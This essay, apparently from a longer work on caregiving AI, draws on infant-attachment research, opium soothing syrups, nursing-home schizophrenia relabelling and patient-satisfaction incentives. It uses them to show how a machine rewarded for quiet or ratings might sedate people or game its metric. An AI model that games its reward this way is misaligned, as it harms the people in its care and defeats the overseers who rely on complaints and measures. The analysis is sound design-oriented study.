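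Ainsworth observed that mothers who misread their babies tend to do so in their own favour. A mother who doesn't want to be disturbed takes fussing for tiredness and puts the baby to bed. A mother in a hurry takes a pause in feeding as a sign that the baby is full. Steven Byrnes's theory predicts that a carer moved only by sympathy will likewise learn to believe that the sufferer is fine. Ainsworth thought that mothers who had some insight into their own wishes and moods distorted their babies' signals less. An engineer might get part of this benefit by training the program that interprets cries separately from the program that earns reward for ending them, so that the first program isn't rewarded for a convenient mistake.

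A machine that sedates a girl with an infected ear could score well on three of the four parts of Ainsworth's sensitivity scale, because it detected the cry, identified it as pain and responded at once. It fails only on whether the response was appropriate, for which Ainsworth gives examples but no formula. The sensitive mother picks the baby up when he seems to want it and puts him down when he wants to explore. She soothes him until he is cheerful again, though she knows that sometimes a few words or a distraction will do. An observer has to know a good deal about babies to apply this part, so the scale can't replace a judge who already understands what the baby needs.

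A sensitive mother can refuse her baby's demand, but she still shows him that she has understood it and offers him something else. In the first year, a fitting response is usually whatever the baby seems to want. From about the second year, Ainsworth recommends a compromise between that and what will make him feel secure and competent in the long run. She calls this a tricky judgement, because adults do many things "for the baby's own good" that in fact suit themselves.

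To see whether this matters to the child, researchers mostly use the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure of eight short episodes. The mother twice leaves the room for up to three minutes and returns. Secure infants let her comfort them and go back to playing. Avoidant infants ignore her, and resistant infants seek contact but struggle against it. Later researchers added a "disorganized" class for infants whose behaviour is contradictory or fearful. Ainsworth (1979) reported that the mothers of secure babies had responded more sensitively throughout the first year than the mothers of the other babies. A preface added to the scales in 2006 says that meta-analyses find only a modest relation between how mothers behave and how their infants use them as a secure base. It adds that studies with as much observation as Ainsworth's have found correlations as strong as hers, and that ten or fifteen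 minutes of observation is very unlikely to be enough.

### Does answering a cry prevent the next one?

A baby who gets picked up whenever he cries might learn that crying works and do it more, or he might learn to expect help and cry less because he feels safe. Bell and Ainsworth (1972), in *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness*, followed 26 middle-class mothers and their infants through the first year, visiting each home for about four hours every three weeks. Babies whose mothers had responded promptly and consistently in one three-month period tended to cry less often and for less time in later ones. Picking the baby up was the most effective way to end a cry, but a mother's promptness predicted the decline in crying better than her skill at soothing did.

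If that last result holds, it is relevant to designing a caregiving drive, because a machine rewarded for ending cries would practise the skill that mattered less.

The result has not held up well. Jacob Gewirtz and Elizabeth Boyd objected in 1977 that Bell and Ainsworth had not allowed for how much each baby cried to begin with. Suppose one baby cries for ten minutes an hour all year and another for four, and both mothers leave half the crying unanswered, so that the first baby has five unanswered minutes an hour and the second has two. The baby with more unanswered crying in the spring will also cry more in the summer, although neither mother has affected how much her baby cries. Gewirtz and Boyd added that the two measures depend on each other from the start, because a mother can't ignore a cry that never happens. Bell and Ainsworth accepted several of the technical points but thought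 the criticism amounted only to "not proven", and expected later research to support them.

In *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?*, Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn tried to settle the question by visiting 50 Dutch families twelve times each over nine months. The Baltimore observers sometimes had to guess how long a cry lasted. The Dutch team put a wireless microphone in the room with the baby and timed the cries and the mother's spoken responses from the tape. An observer timed her other responses, such as picking the baby up, by pressing keys on a portable computer. The raw figures were much like those from Baltimore. Median crying fell from 5.9 minutes an hour in the first three months to 2.9 in the last three, and mothers who left more crying unanswered in the first three months had babies who cried more in the next three (a correlation of 0.53). When the researchers adjusted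 for how much the babies had cried in the first three months, the correlation dropped to 0.03.

Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn also found that crying fell somewhat more steeply over the first half-year in babies whose mothers had left a larger share of their early crying unanswered (a standardized coefficient of −0.28, p < 0.05). After that, they found no relation in either direction. They suggest that parents should answer severe distress, such as a cry of pain, at once, but that a short delay with mild fussing may give the baby a chance to cope, an approach they call *differential responsiveness*. This is a hypothesis, since their analysis did not separate pain cries from fussing, and they say that only experiments could test it properly.

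Parents can also easily credit a method with a decline in crying that would have happened anyway. Barr, Konner and colleagues, in *Crying in !Kung San Infants*, describe how crying usually rises in the first weeks of life, peaks in the second month and falls in the third and fourth. A parent who starts any new routine at ten weeks will probably see crying decrease, whether or not the routine helps.

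Both sides in this dispute measured success by how much the babies cried. That is the wrong measure for an engineer, whichever side is right. The sedative reduces crying faster than either policy. And if delay does reduce crying, the baby may have learned to settle himself, or he may have stopped expecting anyone to come, and a microphone would record the same silence in either case.

### Middling coordination

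Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues (2001) found that a carer can be too closely attuned to a baby. They made 410 sound recordings of 88 four-month-old infants and their mothers, with each other and each with a stranger, at home and in a laboratory. A computer registered only who was making a sound. The researchers then measured *coordination*, which is how much better they could predict one partner's timing if they knew the other's, after allowing for each partner's own rhythm. A mother scores high if, for example, her pauses lengthen whenever her baby's do.

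At twelve months the infants went through the Strange Situation and took the Bayley Scales, a test of mental development. Secure attachment was associated with coordination in the middle of the range. *Review of Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy* (Auerbach, 2004) reports that very high coordination between mother and infant predicted disorganized attachment, while infants who adjusted little to the stranger were more likely to be avoidant. The best Bayley scores, however, were associated with high coordination between the infant and the stranger in the laboratory. Recordings with the stranger accounted for eight times as much of the variation in Bayley scores as recordings with the mother.

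Jaffe and colleagues measured timing rather than help. They also tested many relations, and Auerbach, who admires the work, worries that they did not correct for this and that some of the findings may be due to chance. Nor can a correlation show that close coordination causes harm. Auerbach mentions that very high coordination may indicate wariness, or an attempt to make up for something already going wrong. In that case, unease would cause the close tracking, and teaching the mother to track less would not help.

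*Testing the mid-range model* (Mitsven, Prince and colleagues, 2021) later tested the idea on far more families, with 625 mothers and infants from four American sites. Many of the families were poor, and many of the infants had been exposed to drugs before birth. At four months, each mother played with her baby for two minutes, held her face still and silent for two minutes, then played again. Coders rated both faces every second on a four-point scale from negative to positive. A mother's *responsivity* was how far her rating followed a change in her baby's rating a second earlier. It averaged 0.06 of a point for each point of change in the baby's rating, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so even responsive mothers were far from copying their babies.

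Mothers at either extreme of responsivity were more likely to have infants with disorganized attachment at eighteen months. The coefficients in Mitsven and colleagues' paper imply a risk of roughly 7 per cent for a mother of average responsivity, 13 per cent for one two standard deviations above the average, and 22 per cent for one two standard deviations below, with everything else at its average. On these figures, it is worse to respond too little than too much. Only 57 infants were disorganized, so the estimates at the extremes rest on few cases. Responsivity had no detectable relation to whether an infant was secure or insecure, though such a relation was part of what the earlier study had claimed.

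Hane, Feldstein and Dernetz rated 35 mothers for sensitivity in Ainsworth's sense and measured how closely they coordinated some of their speech with their babies'. The most sensitive mothers showed moderate coordination, but an engineer should not conclude that a machine ought to answer six cries out of ten. The mothers were presumably not aiming for a moderate score. A mother who responds to what matters and lets the rest go will get one without trying, and a machine that ignored cries at random could get the same score while missing the ones that mattered. *On the Origins of Disorganized Attachment II* (Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues, 2012) also found that the mothers of infants who later showed disorganized attachment had withdrawn emotionally when their babies were intensely distressed, which is the worst time to withhold attention.

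Only an experiment that changes how parents respond can show what their responses cause. In one of the larger ones, described in *Addressing the Evidence Gap*, Cassidy and colleagues randomly assigned mothers to a parenting course called Circle of Security or to a control group, and had complete data for 141. Mothers who took the course reported fewer unsupportive responses to their children's distress, and their children were better at restraining their impulses. The children's attachment was no more secure on average. It was more secure among children whose mothers tended to avoid closeness and less secure among the rest, though these results are shaky because the subgroups were small. Advice to respond more warmly may therefore help some carers but not others.

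### Winnicott's good-enough mother

The paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott explained why perfect responsiveness might be bad for a child, half a century before anyone measured it. *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (Winnicott, 1958) describes a good-enough mother who at first adapts almost completely to her infant's needs, then adapts less and less, "according to the infant's growing ability to deal with her failure". *The maturational processes and the facilitating environment* (Winnicott, 1965) calls this a "carefully graduated failure of adaptation".

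Winnicott gives reasons for both stages. At first the breast arrives just when the infant wants it, so it seems to him that wanting produced it. Without this experience, an infant could not begin to form a relationship with the outside world. But if his mother always supplied exactly what he wanted the moment he wanted it, she would be no more real to him than a hallucination. Her small failures show him that she exists apart from him. He learns to bear them by finding out that frustration ends, sucking his thumb, remembering and imagining. If she goes on adapting almost exactly to his wants for too long, Winnicott says, it can disturb him. In his account the mother cuts back for the sake of the child himself, whereas in the theory of parent-offspring conflict she does so for the sake of her other young.

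His evidence is clinical. In one family, the mother breast-fed her first son for seven months. He never had a bottle or a dummy, never sucked his thumb, and had nothing to fall back on when she weaned him. He developed asthma, and as a grown man was still powerfully attached to her. Her second son had one bottle a day alongside the breast, and he sucked his thumb. She weaned him at four months without trouble, and soon afterwards he took up a corner of his blanket, which he called his "Baa". The story fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. The mother had been lonely and anxious with her first baby and was more experienced with her second, and the boys may simply have been different.

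Winnicott calls the second boy's blanket, his Baa, "a sedative which always worked". If anyone gave it to him when he was anxious, he sucked it and calmed down, and near bedtime he fell asleep within minutes. A machine that counted quiet minutes could not distinguish the blanket from a drug. But the boy had chosen the blanket, could pick it up and put it down, and, except near bedtime, stayed awake and himself while he held it. Winnicott thought that a healthy child slowly loses interest in such an object as his other interests spread, so nobody needs to take it away. This suggests judging anything a machine uses to calm a person by whether the person controls it and can outgrow it.

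Winnicott's rule would be hard for a machine to follow. The machine would have to estimate how much frustration a baby can bear in a given week, keep her frustration a little below that limit, and update the estimate as she grows. If it misjudged, the error might well serve its own objective, just as mistaking fussing for tiredness suits the mothers who do it.

### Letting babies cry at bedtime

Sleep training is the closest thing to an experiment on deliberate delay, and researchers can assign parents to it at random. Gradisar, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral Interventions for Infant Sleep Problems*, divided 43 infants aged six to sixteen months into three groups. The parents of fourteen infants used *graduated extinction*, which NEJM Journal Watch describes as gradually delaying the response to the infant's cry. The parents of fifteen used *bedtime fading*, which means gradually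 moving bedtime later. The parents of the other fourteen received only basic information about infant sleep. The researchers tracked sleep with diaries and a movement sensor, and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, in the infants' saliva.

Shaughnessy, who summarized the trial for family doctors, reports that infants in both treated groups fell asleep sooner and woke less often than the controls. Their cortisol was slightly lower, and their mothers' stress fell moderately over the first month. The groups did not differ in attachment security, which is evidence that a few minutes' delay at bedtime does not seriously harm a baby. However, with fourteen infants in a group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate harm to attachment.

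The trial gives Winnicott less support than it seems to. His theory predicts that infants of this age can bear some delay, and apparently they can. He also claimed that they gain something from the frustration. Bedtime fading improved sleep without asking parents to delay their response to crying, so the better sleep may have had nothing to do with learning to bear frustration. No group of infants received unusually exact and prolonged adaptation to their needs, so the trial could not show whether that disturbs a child.

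Critics of sleep training argue that a baby left to cry may fall silent while still in distress. They cite studies in which unanswered distress raised cortisol. *Neurobiological limits and the somatic significance of love*, which draws on interviews about parenting programmes in Scotland, shows how the argument reaches families. Some of the people interviewed linked leaving babies to cry with Romania's orphanages. The comparison is poor because those children lacked a responsive adult all day, whereas a sleep-trained baby sees his parents again in the morning. But the critics are right that quiet alone doesn't show that distress has ended, and engineers should also require a second kind of evidence from the household machine.

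The second kind of evidence is limited so far. *Do responsive sleep interventions impact mental health in mother/infant dyads* describes a pilot trial that compared controlled crying with a method in which parents keep responding. Cortisol did not differ between the groups, but they contained only seven, six and four infants. Night waking fell significantly among the seven whose parents kept responding.

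A larger trial, *A randomized controlled trial of an intervention for infants’ behavioral sleep problems*, enrolled 235 families with infants of six to eight months and gave parents a two-hour class and four telephone calls. Its main measures of success were fewer wakings at night and parents' ratings of how severe the problem was. Both are reasonable goals, since exhausted parents are worse at noticing and interpreting things. But a nightly sedative would improve both measures, so training a machine on them would train it to sedate infants.

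Which signals a parent responds to may matter more than how fast the parent responds. The review *Infant sleep as a topic in healthcare guidance of parents* includes a study by Voltaire and Teti of 107 families. Night waking fell more steeply among infants whose parents came to them more often in response to distress during the first three months. Among infants who mostly slept alone, it fell more slowly when parents often visited them while they were not distressed. These results fit the idea that babies settle best if somebody comes when they call and leaves them alone when they don't. But at least the first result could also arise because night waking has further to fall in babies who wake and cry a lot at first.

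One of the Scottish interviewees described the advice to leave babies to cry themselves to sleep "once they're fed, and they're changed, and they're comfy". Delay is defensible only after the carer has ruled out hunger, pain and illness, so it would not be defensible for the girl with the infected ear. At five months, she is also younger than the infants in either of the trials that give an age range.

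### Too much help

Carers can also do harm by helping too much. Ainsworth's second scale rates how much a mother interferes with what her baby is already doing, based on both the physical force she uses and how often she interrupts. Some highly interfering mothers are never rough, but they are "at" the baby most of the time, instructing and directing him. Ainsworth thought such a mother had no respect for her baby as a separate person whose activities have "a validity of their own". A machine that never tires and has nothing else to do would easily fall into this pattern, especially if it were rewarded for each helpful act.

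For older children, the best-known evidence concerns anxiety. In 2007 Bryce McLeod, Jeffrey Wood and John Weisz pooled 47 studies and found that parenting as a whole accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in children's anxiety. How far parents let children act for themselves accounted for about 18 per cent, and warmth for less than 1 per cent. As with crying, the child may be influencing the parent, since a timid child prompts a parent to step in. Parents who are anxious themselves may also pass on both their anxiety and their overprotectiveness. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a carer by affection alone, because an overprotective parent may be very affectionate.

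How much independence is right also depends on where a child lives. A parent on a busy road has good reason to hold a child's hand where a parent in a village would let go. Most of the detailed studies of crying cover narrow groups, namely middle-class families in Baltimore and non-immigrant Dutch families in which the parents divided their roles in the traditional way. Ainsworth's highest rating, a 9, describes one woman closely absorbed in one baby. Where grandmothers, neighbours and older children share the work, an infant may get prompt and fitting care from six people, none of whom would score 9. Whether a baby has a "sleep problem" also depends partly on whether the family expects the baby to sleep alone. The requirement that somebody works out what the child needs probably applies more widely than any particular speed of response.

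### Features that might protect against sedation

These studies suggest several features of human care that might keep a carer from settling for a quiet child. Treating a cry as information about its cause comes directly from Ainsworth. Tolerating some distress and withdrawing help come from Winnicott and the research on sleep and independence. Two other features need more explanation.

All carers make mistakes often, and good ones correct them. Ainsworth gives 7 out of 9 to a mother who sometimes misses a cue, and she considers it important that an interaction ends satisfactorily. In the still-face experiment, babies became more engaged when their mothers started to play again, though Mitsven and colleagues found them less engaged than they had been at first. Many psychologists believe that babies learn from such repairs that trouble passes and that they can help to end it, but this is an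 interpretation that the experiment did not test. For a machine, repair means noticing afterwards that the rattle did not help and looking for another cause. A machine rewarded for the first quiet minute has no reason to do this.

Parents also rarely care for a child unobserved. A grandmother may ask why the baby is so sleepy, or a nurse may weigh him. Gopnik and colleagues stress that many people may care for the same person, and describe care of the old as a negotiation between the old person, relatives, paid carers, health experts and whoever pays. Other people can see things that the main carer misses. In the study by Jaffe and colleagues, recordings of an infant with a stranger predicted attachment as well as recordings with the mother. Parents probably treat children better because others may ask questions, though none of this research shows it. Such questions help only if the people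 asking them want more than a quiet child.

| Feature | What researchers have observed | What remains interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a cry as information about a cause | Mothers of secure babies responded more sensitively throughout the first year (Ainsworth) | That their sensitivity made the babies secure |
| Tolerating distress that serves learning | Infants over six months slept better when parents delayed responding, with no harm detected in a small trial (Gradisar and colleagues) | That the distress taught them anything |
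| Withdrawing help as skill grows | Children whose parents let them act for themselves tend to be less anxious | That stepping back reduces anxiety, and that overly exact care disturbs infants (Winnicott) |
| Repairing mistakes | Babies re-engage after their mother's face has been still, but not completely (Mitsven and colleagues) | That repair teaches them to cope |
| Answering to other carers | Several people usually share and negotiate care (Gopnik and colleagues) | That their questions keep the main carer honest |

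The features are safer together than apart. A machine that had learned only to tolerate distress would let the girl cry all night with an infected ear, and could cite the sleep trials to justify it. If it instead treated every sound as an urgent message, it would bother her all day. The machine also needs to know how much she can do before it withdraws help, and her silence is poor evidence of that.

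Nearly all of this research is about people whose abilities are growing, but the grandfather may be losing his. If he forgets more each month, the machine ought to help him more with the bills and still leave him the jobs he can do, such as rocking the baby. Essays in the collection edited by Gopnik and colleagues argue that old people's need to be independent and useful should count as much as their need for help. A machine that copied parents too literally would have learned to reduce its help on a timetable, and would keep doing so as he got worse.

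## Records of human carers who quieted people instead of helping them

In the 1800s, many parents drugged crying babies with sweet syrups that any chemist sold. Most parents today would not, but nothing suggests that nineteenth-century parents loved their children less. Instincts can't have changed much in 150 years, so something else must explain most of the difference. Other carers have since taken similar shortcuts with old people, toddlers and perhaps patients in general.

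### Opium for infants

Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup went on sale in the United States in 1845 as a remedy for teething and restless babies. In 1869 an army doctor named Murray described a six-month-old who seemed to be dying after two teaspoonfuls in ten hours. A chemist analysed what was left in the bottle and found nearly a grain (about 65 milligrams) of morphine and related drugs in every ounce. *Teething Syrups and Powders* (1870) reported that the dose on the label would give a six-month-old the equivalent of 20 drops of laudanum, a tincture of opium, every two hours, when four drops had killed a nine-month-old.

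The San Francisco physician M’Nutt, in *Mrs. Winslow’s Soothing Syrup*, described a five-month-old patient, the same age as the girl in our household. The baby slept constantly and would not feed, and its pupils had narrowed. When he asked whether it had been taking opium, the mother said it had taken nothing but soothing syrup. Before the syrup it had been restless and constipated. Opium causes constipation, so the syrup would have stopped the baby complaining while worsening the constipation that made it restless.

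*Death in Soothing Syrup* (1890) reports that a father in Quebec bought a syrup on Sunday for his sick infant, who fell asleep at once and died on Monday morning without waking. The coroner found that nearly 40 per cent of the syrup was liquid extract of opium, and learned that five other families had each lost a child in the same way. The directions were to give a teaspoonful every hour until the child became quiet, which is the same rule the household machine follows. The child who cries longest therefore gets the most opium, and may well be the one who most needs a doctor.

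Hirsh, in *Notes on a Case of Poisoning from Mrs. Winslow’s Soothing Syrup*, recorded how such a rule worked over one night. A boy of twenty months had colic after eating unpeeled apple. His mother gave him half a teaspoonful of the syrup at four in the afternoon and another at eight. He dozed until three in the morning, when the pain made him whine again, and at five she gave him a third dose. He was still crying 45 minutes later, so she gave him a fourth. He then sank into a stupor, and she became alarmed.

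Some carers had strong reasons to want quiet. In England, mothers who worked in factories or fields gave their babies Godfrey's Cordial, another opium syrup, so that they could work a full day, and some hired nurses used it to save themselves trouble. But Hirsh's patient got his syrup because a friend had recommended it to his mother. *Poisoning Children* (1885) reports that forty years earlier almost every mother thought her child needed an opium medicine to sleep. This claim comes from somebody's memory and is probably exaggerated, but it suggests that parental affection is a weak safeguard when a drug is cheap and few people understand the danger.

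Regulation came slowly. *Poisoning by Winslow's Soothing Syrup* quotes the editors of a medical journal, who in 1868 wanted the law to prohibit the syrup. By 1885 druggists in America and elsewhere had to label opium medicines as poison, but some dealers disguised the taste and went on selling them as cordials and soothing syrups. A medical journal's column, *Annotations*, described a chemist who sent a sedative for a fretful girl he had probably never seen, and she died. The report mentioned no punishment, and the chemist was told only that he should have made sure the family could read. In the United States, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required manufacturers to state on the label how much opium or morphine a medicine contained. The Act did not ban the syrups, but parents could now learn from the label what M'Nutt's visitor had not known.

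### A diagnosis that improves the rating

Those parents mostly mistook drugged sleep for relief. Staff who give antipsychotics to nursing-home residents with dementia have less excuse, because the drugs carry the US Food and Drug Administration's strongest warning about their use in these patients. Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and some similar illnesses, but they can also sedate. A resident with dementia who shouts or hits out may be frightened or in pain, and the drug can quiet her before anyone finds out which. According to the warning, in trials that typically lasted ten weeks, about 4.5 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with about 2.6 per cent on a placebo, or roughly one extra death for every fifty people treated.

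Some residents do need antipsychotics, as some dying patients need palliative sedation, so regulators have not banned them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, publishes the percentage of each home's residents who get the drugs and counts it towards the home's star rating. According to CMS, the national figure for long-stay residents fell from about 24% at the end of 2011 to about 15% by 2019. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, which seems sensible because the drugs are meant to treat it. But a home can therefore improve its rating by diagnosing more residents with schizophrenia, as well as by giving fewer residents the drugs.

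*Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), a review of 40 inspections by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), reports that many homes lowered their recorded rate of antipsychotic use by diagnosing residents with schizophrenia, which removed them from the count. One home's rate fell from more than 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years, while staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records. To produce a similar fall by relabelling alone, a home with 100 residents, 80 of them on the drugs, would have to relabel 79 of those 80. That would leave one person on the drugs among the 21 still counted, or just under 5 per cent, without reducing anyone's medication.

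Some homes did this routinely, using computers to flag residents who had the drug without the diagnosis so that nurses could add it. Staff at two homes said company officials had told them to diagnose schizophrenia in residents with any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma. One director of nursing called it bad practice, but said everybody knew that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures".

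The false label also weakened other safeguards. A pharmacist has to review each resident's drugs every month and question any antipsychotic that lacks a suitable diagnosis, so some doctors supplied a false one. Once staff had the label as an answer to a resident's behaviour, they could also stop looking for the cause, as happened with the girl's infected ear. One 85-year-old with the label probably had a sudden illness, but nobody had done the laboratory tests that might have identified it.

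The inspectors chose these 40 cases partly because they involved misuse of the drugs, so they can't show how common the practice is. Insurance records give a better idea. In 2022 HHS OIG counted residents whose homes had reported schizophrenia but whose Medicare claims didn't include the diagnosis. The number rose by 194 per cent between 2015 and 2019, from about 6,400 to about 19,000 according to Skilled Nursing News' *Remaining ‘High and Unchanged’ For A Decade, OIG Report Slams Nursing Home* (2022). In 99 homes, at least a fifth of the residents had an unsupported diagnosis. An earlier comparison found that over 29,000 of 98,227 residents with a reported diagnosis had no claim to support it, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, and 71 per cent of those had a claim for an antipsychotic. This total is higher, presumably because the inspectors searched the claims differently. A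 missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, but schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, and illness alone can hardly explain such a fast rise.

Even the genuine part of the decline in antipsychotic use may overstate how much the homes improved. From 2011 to 2019, doctors prescribed a psychotropic drug for about 80 per cent of long-stay residents, according to ECRI's *OIG* (2022). Psychotropics are a much broader class than antipsychotics and include antidepressants, which many residents may need. But the proportion stayed high while the antipsychotic figure fell, so some homes may have switched to drugs that the measure did not count.

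CMS has audited homes' records since 2023 and lowers the ratings of those that report schizophrenia without evidence. It also planned to publish, from 28 January 2026, a revised measure that checks insurance claims for both the drug and the diagnosis. This should catch a nurse who only types "schizophrenia" into an assessment. It would work less well against a doctor, because a medical director who will diagnose a 77-year-old without seeing her could also put the diagnosis on a claim. The assessment and the claim would then agree for the same reason that the microphone and the camera agreed in the model of the sedated baby.

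HHS OIG wants CMS to publish its audits, watch for homes that keep "correcting" old records, and make sure families know about the drugs. It still lists all three recommendations as unimplemented, with the next update due in May 2027. CMS replied, fairly, that its own inspections had uncovered these cases.

### A tablet for a tantrum

Giving a child a screen is less harmful than giving them opium, and a cartoon on a long flight helps both the child and the other passengers. But when parents routinely hand a phone or tablet to an upset child, the tantrum stops quickly, which is a relief to a tired parent, and the child may get less practice in calming down. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, argues in Michigan Medicine's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire* that a device distracts a child from a feeling without teaching any skill.

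Radesky and her colleagues surveyed the parents of 422 children aged three to five, then again after three and six months. They asked parents how likely they were to give their child a device when the child was upset, and to rate the child's emotional reactivity, which includes sudden changes of mood. Among boys, using devices for calming one standard deviation more at three months was associated with 0.20 of a standard deviation more reactivity at six months (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30), after adjusting for reactivity at three months. Among children of either sex with energetic, impulsive temperaments, the figure was 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22). They found no such link among girls, or between the first survey and the second.

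Causation could also run the other way, since parents of explosive children have more tantrums to stop. Following the children over time helps, because the researchers could also estimate the path from reactivity at three months to device use at six months. For boys this was 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21). That is smaller than the 0.20 for the path from device use to later reactivity, but the two intervals overlap, so the study does not establish that device use affects reactivity more than the reverse. For the impulsive children, the path from reactivity to device use was slightly larger, at 0.13. A lasting difference between families, such as an exhausted parent, could also produce both more screen use and more outbursts. The same parent reported both, so a parent having a bad month might also have answered every question more negatively.

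Even if the figures for boys are entirely causal, they don't amount to a runaway spiral. One standard deviation of extra device use would raise reactivity by 0.20, which would raise later device use by only 0.02 (0.20 × 0.10).

Other research has not settled the matter. *Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 265 parents twice about the same habit, but it too relied on parents' reports about both the devices and the children. The review *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* includes a study by Gueron-Sela and colleagues, which found no relation between using devices to manage children's feelings during lockdowns and the children's later behaviour problems. To find out more, researchers would have to ask some randomly chosen parents to try something other than a device.

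For now the remedy is advice such as Radesky's, who suggests helping children to understand and manage their feelings. This takes repetition and an adult who stays calm. A machine could provide the repetition and calm more easily than a parent can. But if its reward counts minutes without crying, giving the child a tablet will still score higher, and the evidence of harm is so uncertain that an inspector would struggle to object.

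### Satisfied patients

The household machine also has a button for rating its service, and American hospitals similarly survey their patients. *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015) reports that patients' survey answers made up 30 per cent of the performance score in a Medicare payment scheme for hospitals in 2014. A doctor who wants a good rating from a patient with back pain can explain why a scan would be useless, or order the scan. Patients can be just as satisfied with the explanation, but explaining takes longer.

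Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, used a national survey of 51,946 adults to test whether patients' satisfaction predicted their later spending and risk of death. Respondents rated how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time, and also rated their care overall. In the following year, care for the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8 per cent more than care for the least satisfied quarter, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1 per cent more. Among the 36,428 people the researchers could follow for deaths, over an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied quarter died at a rate 26 per cent higher than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). All these figures allow for differences in age, income, health and earlier use of care. Leaving out the sickest patients raised the hazard ratio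 to 1.44.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may get more unnecessary tests and treatments, some of them harmful. Hays thinks the effect is implausibly large, since it would make a good experience of care more dangerous than a major chronic illness. He suspects that very sick people get more of their doctors' time and are grateful for it. Only one of the five questions, the one about time, predicted death on its own.

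Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed the same data and separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not. The hazard ratio was 1.26 for non-preventable deaths (p = 0.03) and 1.23 for preventable ones (p = 0.32). This suggests that something other than bad care is involved. But only about a fifth of the deaths were preventable, so the second estimate is imprecise, and it is hardly smaller than the first. The test is also limited because it sorts deaths by whether care could have prevented them, not by whether care caused them.

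Fenton's group tried again with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no relation between satisfaction and death within two years when they adjusted only for factors such as age, sex and income. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57 per cent higher odds of dying, though the link was significant only in women. This could happen without any harmful care, because cheerful people may rate both their doctors and their own health generously. If so, among people who report the same health, the satisfied ones are actually sicker.

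*Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a 2014 review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, finds that better patient experiences often go with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of care. The case that satisfaction raises patients' risk of death is therefore weak. But an engineer can't infer from any of these correlations, good or bad, what would happen if a machine maximized satisfaction. By Goodhart's law, ratings could track good care quite well until somebody's pay, or a machine's reward, depended heavily on them. Fenton and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier research, in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain.

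This dispute has been sharpest over pain. Hospital surveys asked patients whether staff had controlled their pain, and critics feared that doctors would prescribe opioids to protect their scores. Jerant and colleagues mention opioids among the harmful requests that a doctor might grant for this reason. CMS replied, in a statement that Hays (2016) quotes, that pain did not dominate patients' overall ratings of their hospital stay, and that it wanted doctors to discuss treatments other than drugs. This does not fully answer the objection, because a doctor who believes that refusing opioids will lower his rating has a motive to prescribe them, even if he is wrong. CMS decided in 2016 to stop counting the pain questions towards hospitals' payments, and later dropped them from the survey. That removed the incentive but did not establish how much harm it had done. It also removed one reason for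 hospitals to take pain seriously, which matters to patients in agony.

### How anyone found out

In none of these cases could anyone rely on the person being cared for to complain. A baby dosed with morphine is silent. A sedated resident may object less, and staff may discount her objections if her file lists schizophrenia. A child with a tablet is happy to have it, and a satisfied patient has by definition given a good report. An engineer who relies on complaints to detect a bad machine carer is relying on something the machine has learned to suppress.

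Relatives did better when they saw the person and knew what was going on. M'Nutt's visitor and Hirsh's patient's mother both noticed, though late, that a child was too quiet. In the nursing homes, families often did not know that a diagnosis existed. One court-appointed guardian learned of a 78-year-old's schizophrenia only when inspectors asked her about it, and she had to report to a judge the following month. Telling families takes little effort, and a machine could do it automatically, provided that it can't choose which facts to send.

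The people involved found it harder to see patterns across many cases. A family in Quebec might have thought that illness killed their infant, and it took a coroner to connect six deaths. Inspectors exposed the scale of false diagnoses by comparing the homes' reports with insurance claims filed for a different purpose. Research on satisfaction and on screens depended on checking what had happened to people months or years later. This suggests that somebody other than the machine's maker should keep records of health and development and compare households, because a single family might never notice that its baby was slightly drowsier than others.

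All these methods are slow. The 1906 labelling law came 38 years after the editors asked for a ban. CMS began its campaign against needless antipsychotics in 2012 and planned to start checking diagnoses against claims in its public measure only in 2026.

### Carers who don't get tired

These cases may not be relevant to machines. Many of the carers were short of time or money. If that is why they quieted people instead of helping them, a machine that needs no sleep or wages might rock a baby all night instead.

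I expect the comparison with mothers who bought soothing syrup to fail for another reason as well. Most of them wanted a healthy child and did not know what was in the syrup. A modern machine would have that information, which would stop it from giving the syrup if its goal were a healthy child, but would be useful to it if its goal were a quiet one.

The nursing homes are a closer match. Some of the staff and managers knew that the diagnoses were false, and they were pursuing a published number. They cared about the number because of money, but a machine doesn't need that motive if its designers have made a number its reward. A machine can also face something like overwork, which leaves staff too little time for proper care and makes quieting residents easier by comparison. Proper care is already the slower way for the household machine to stop the crying, and its owner may leave it even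 less time for each person by buying one machine for twelve residents.

The people who build, buy and sell machine carers will still face pressures that the machines do not. A company that loses customers whenever babies cry has a motive to change the machine's reward to favour quiet, much as the nursing-home chains had a motive to tell their staff what to write.

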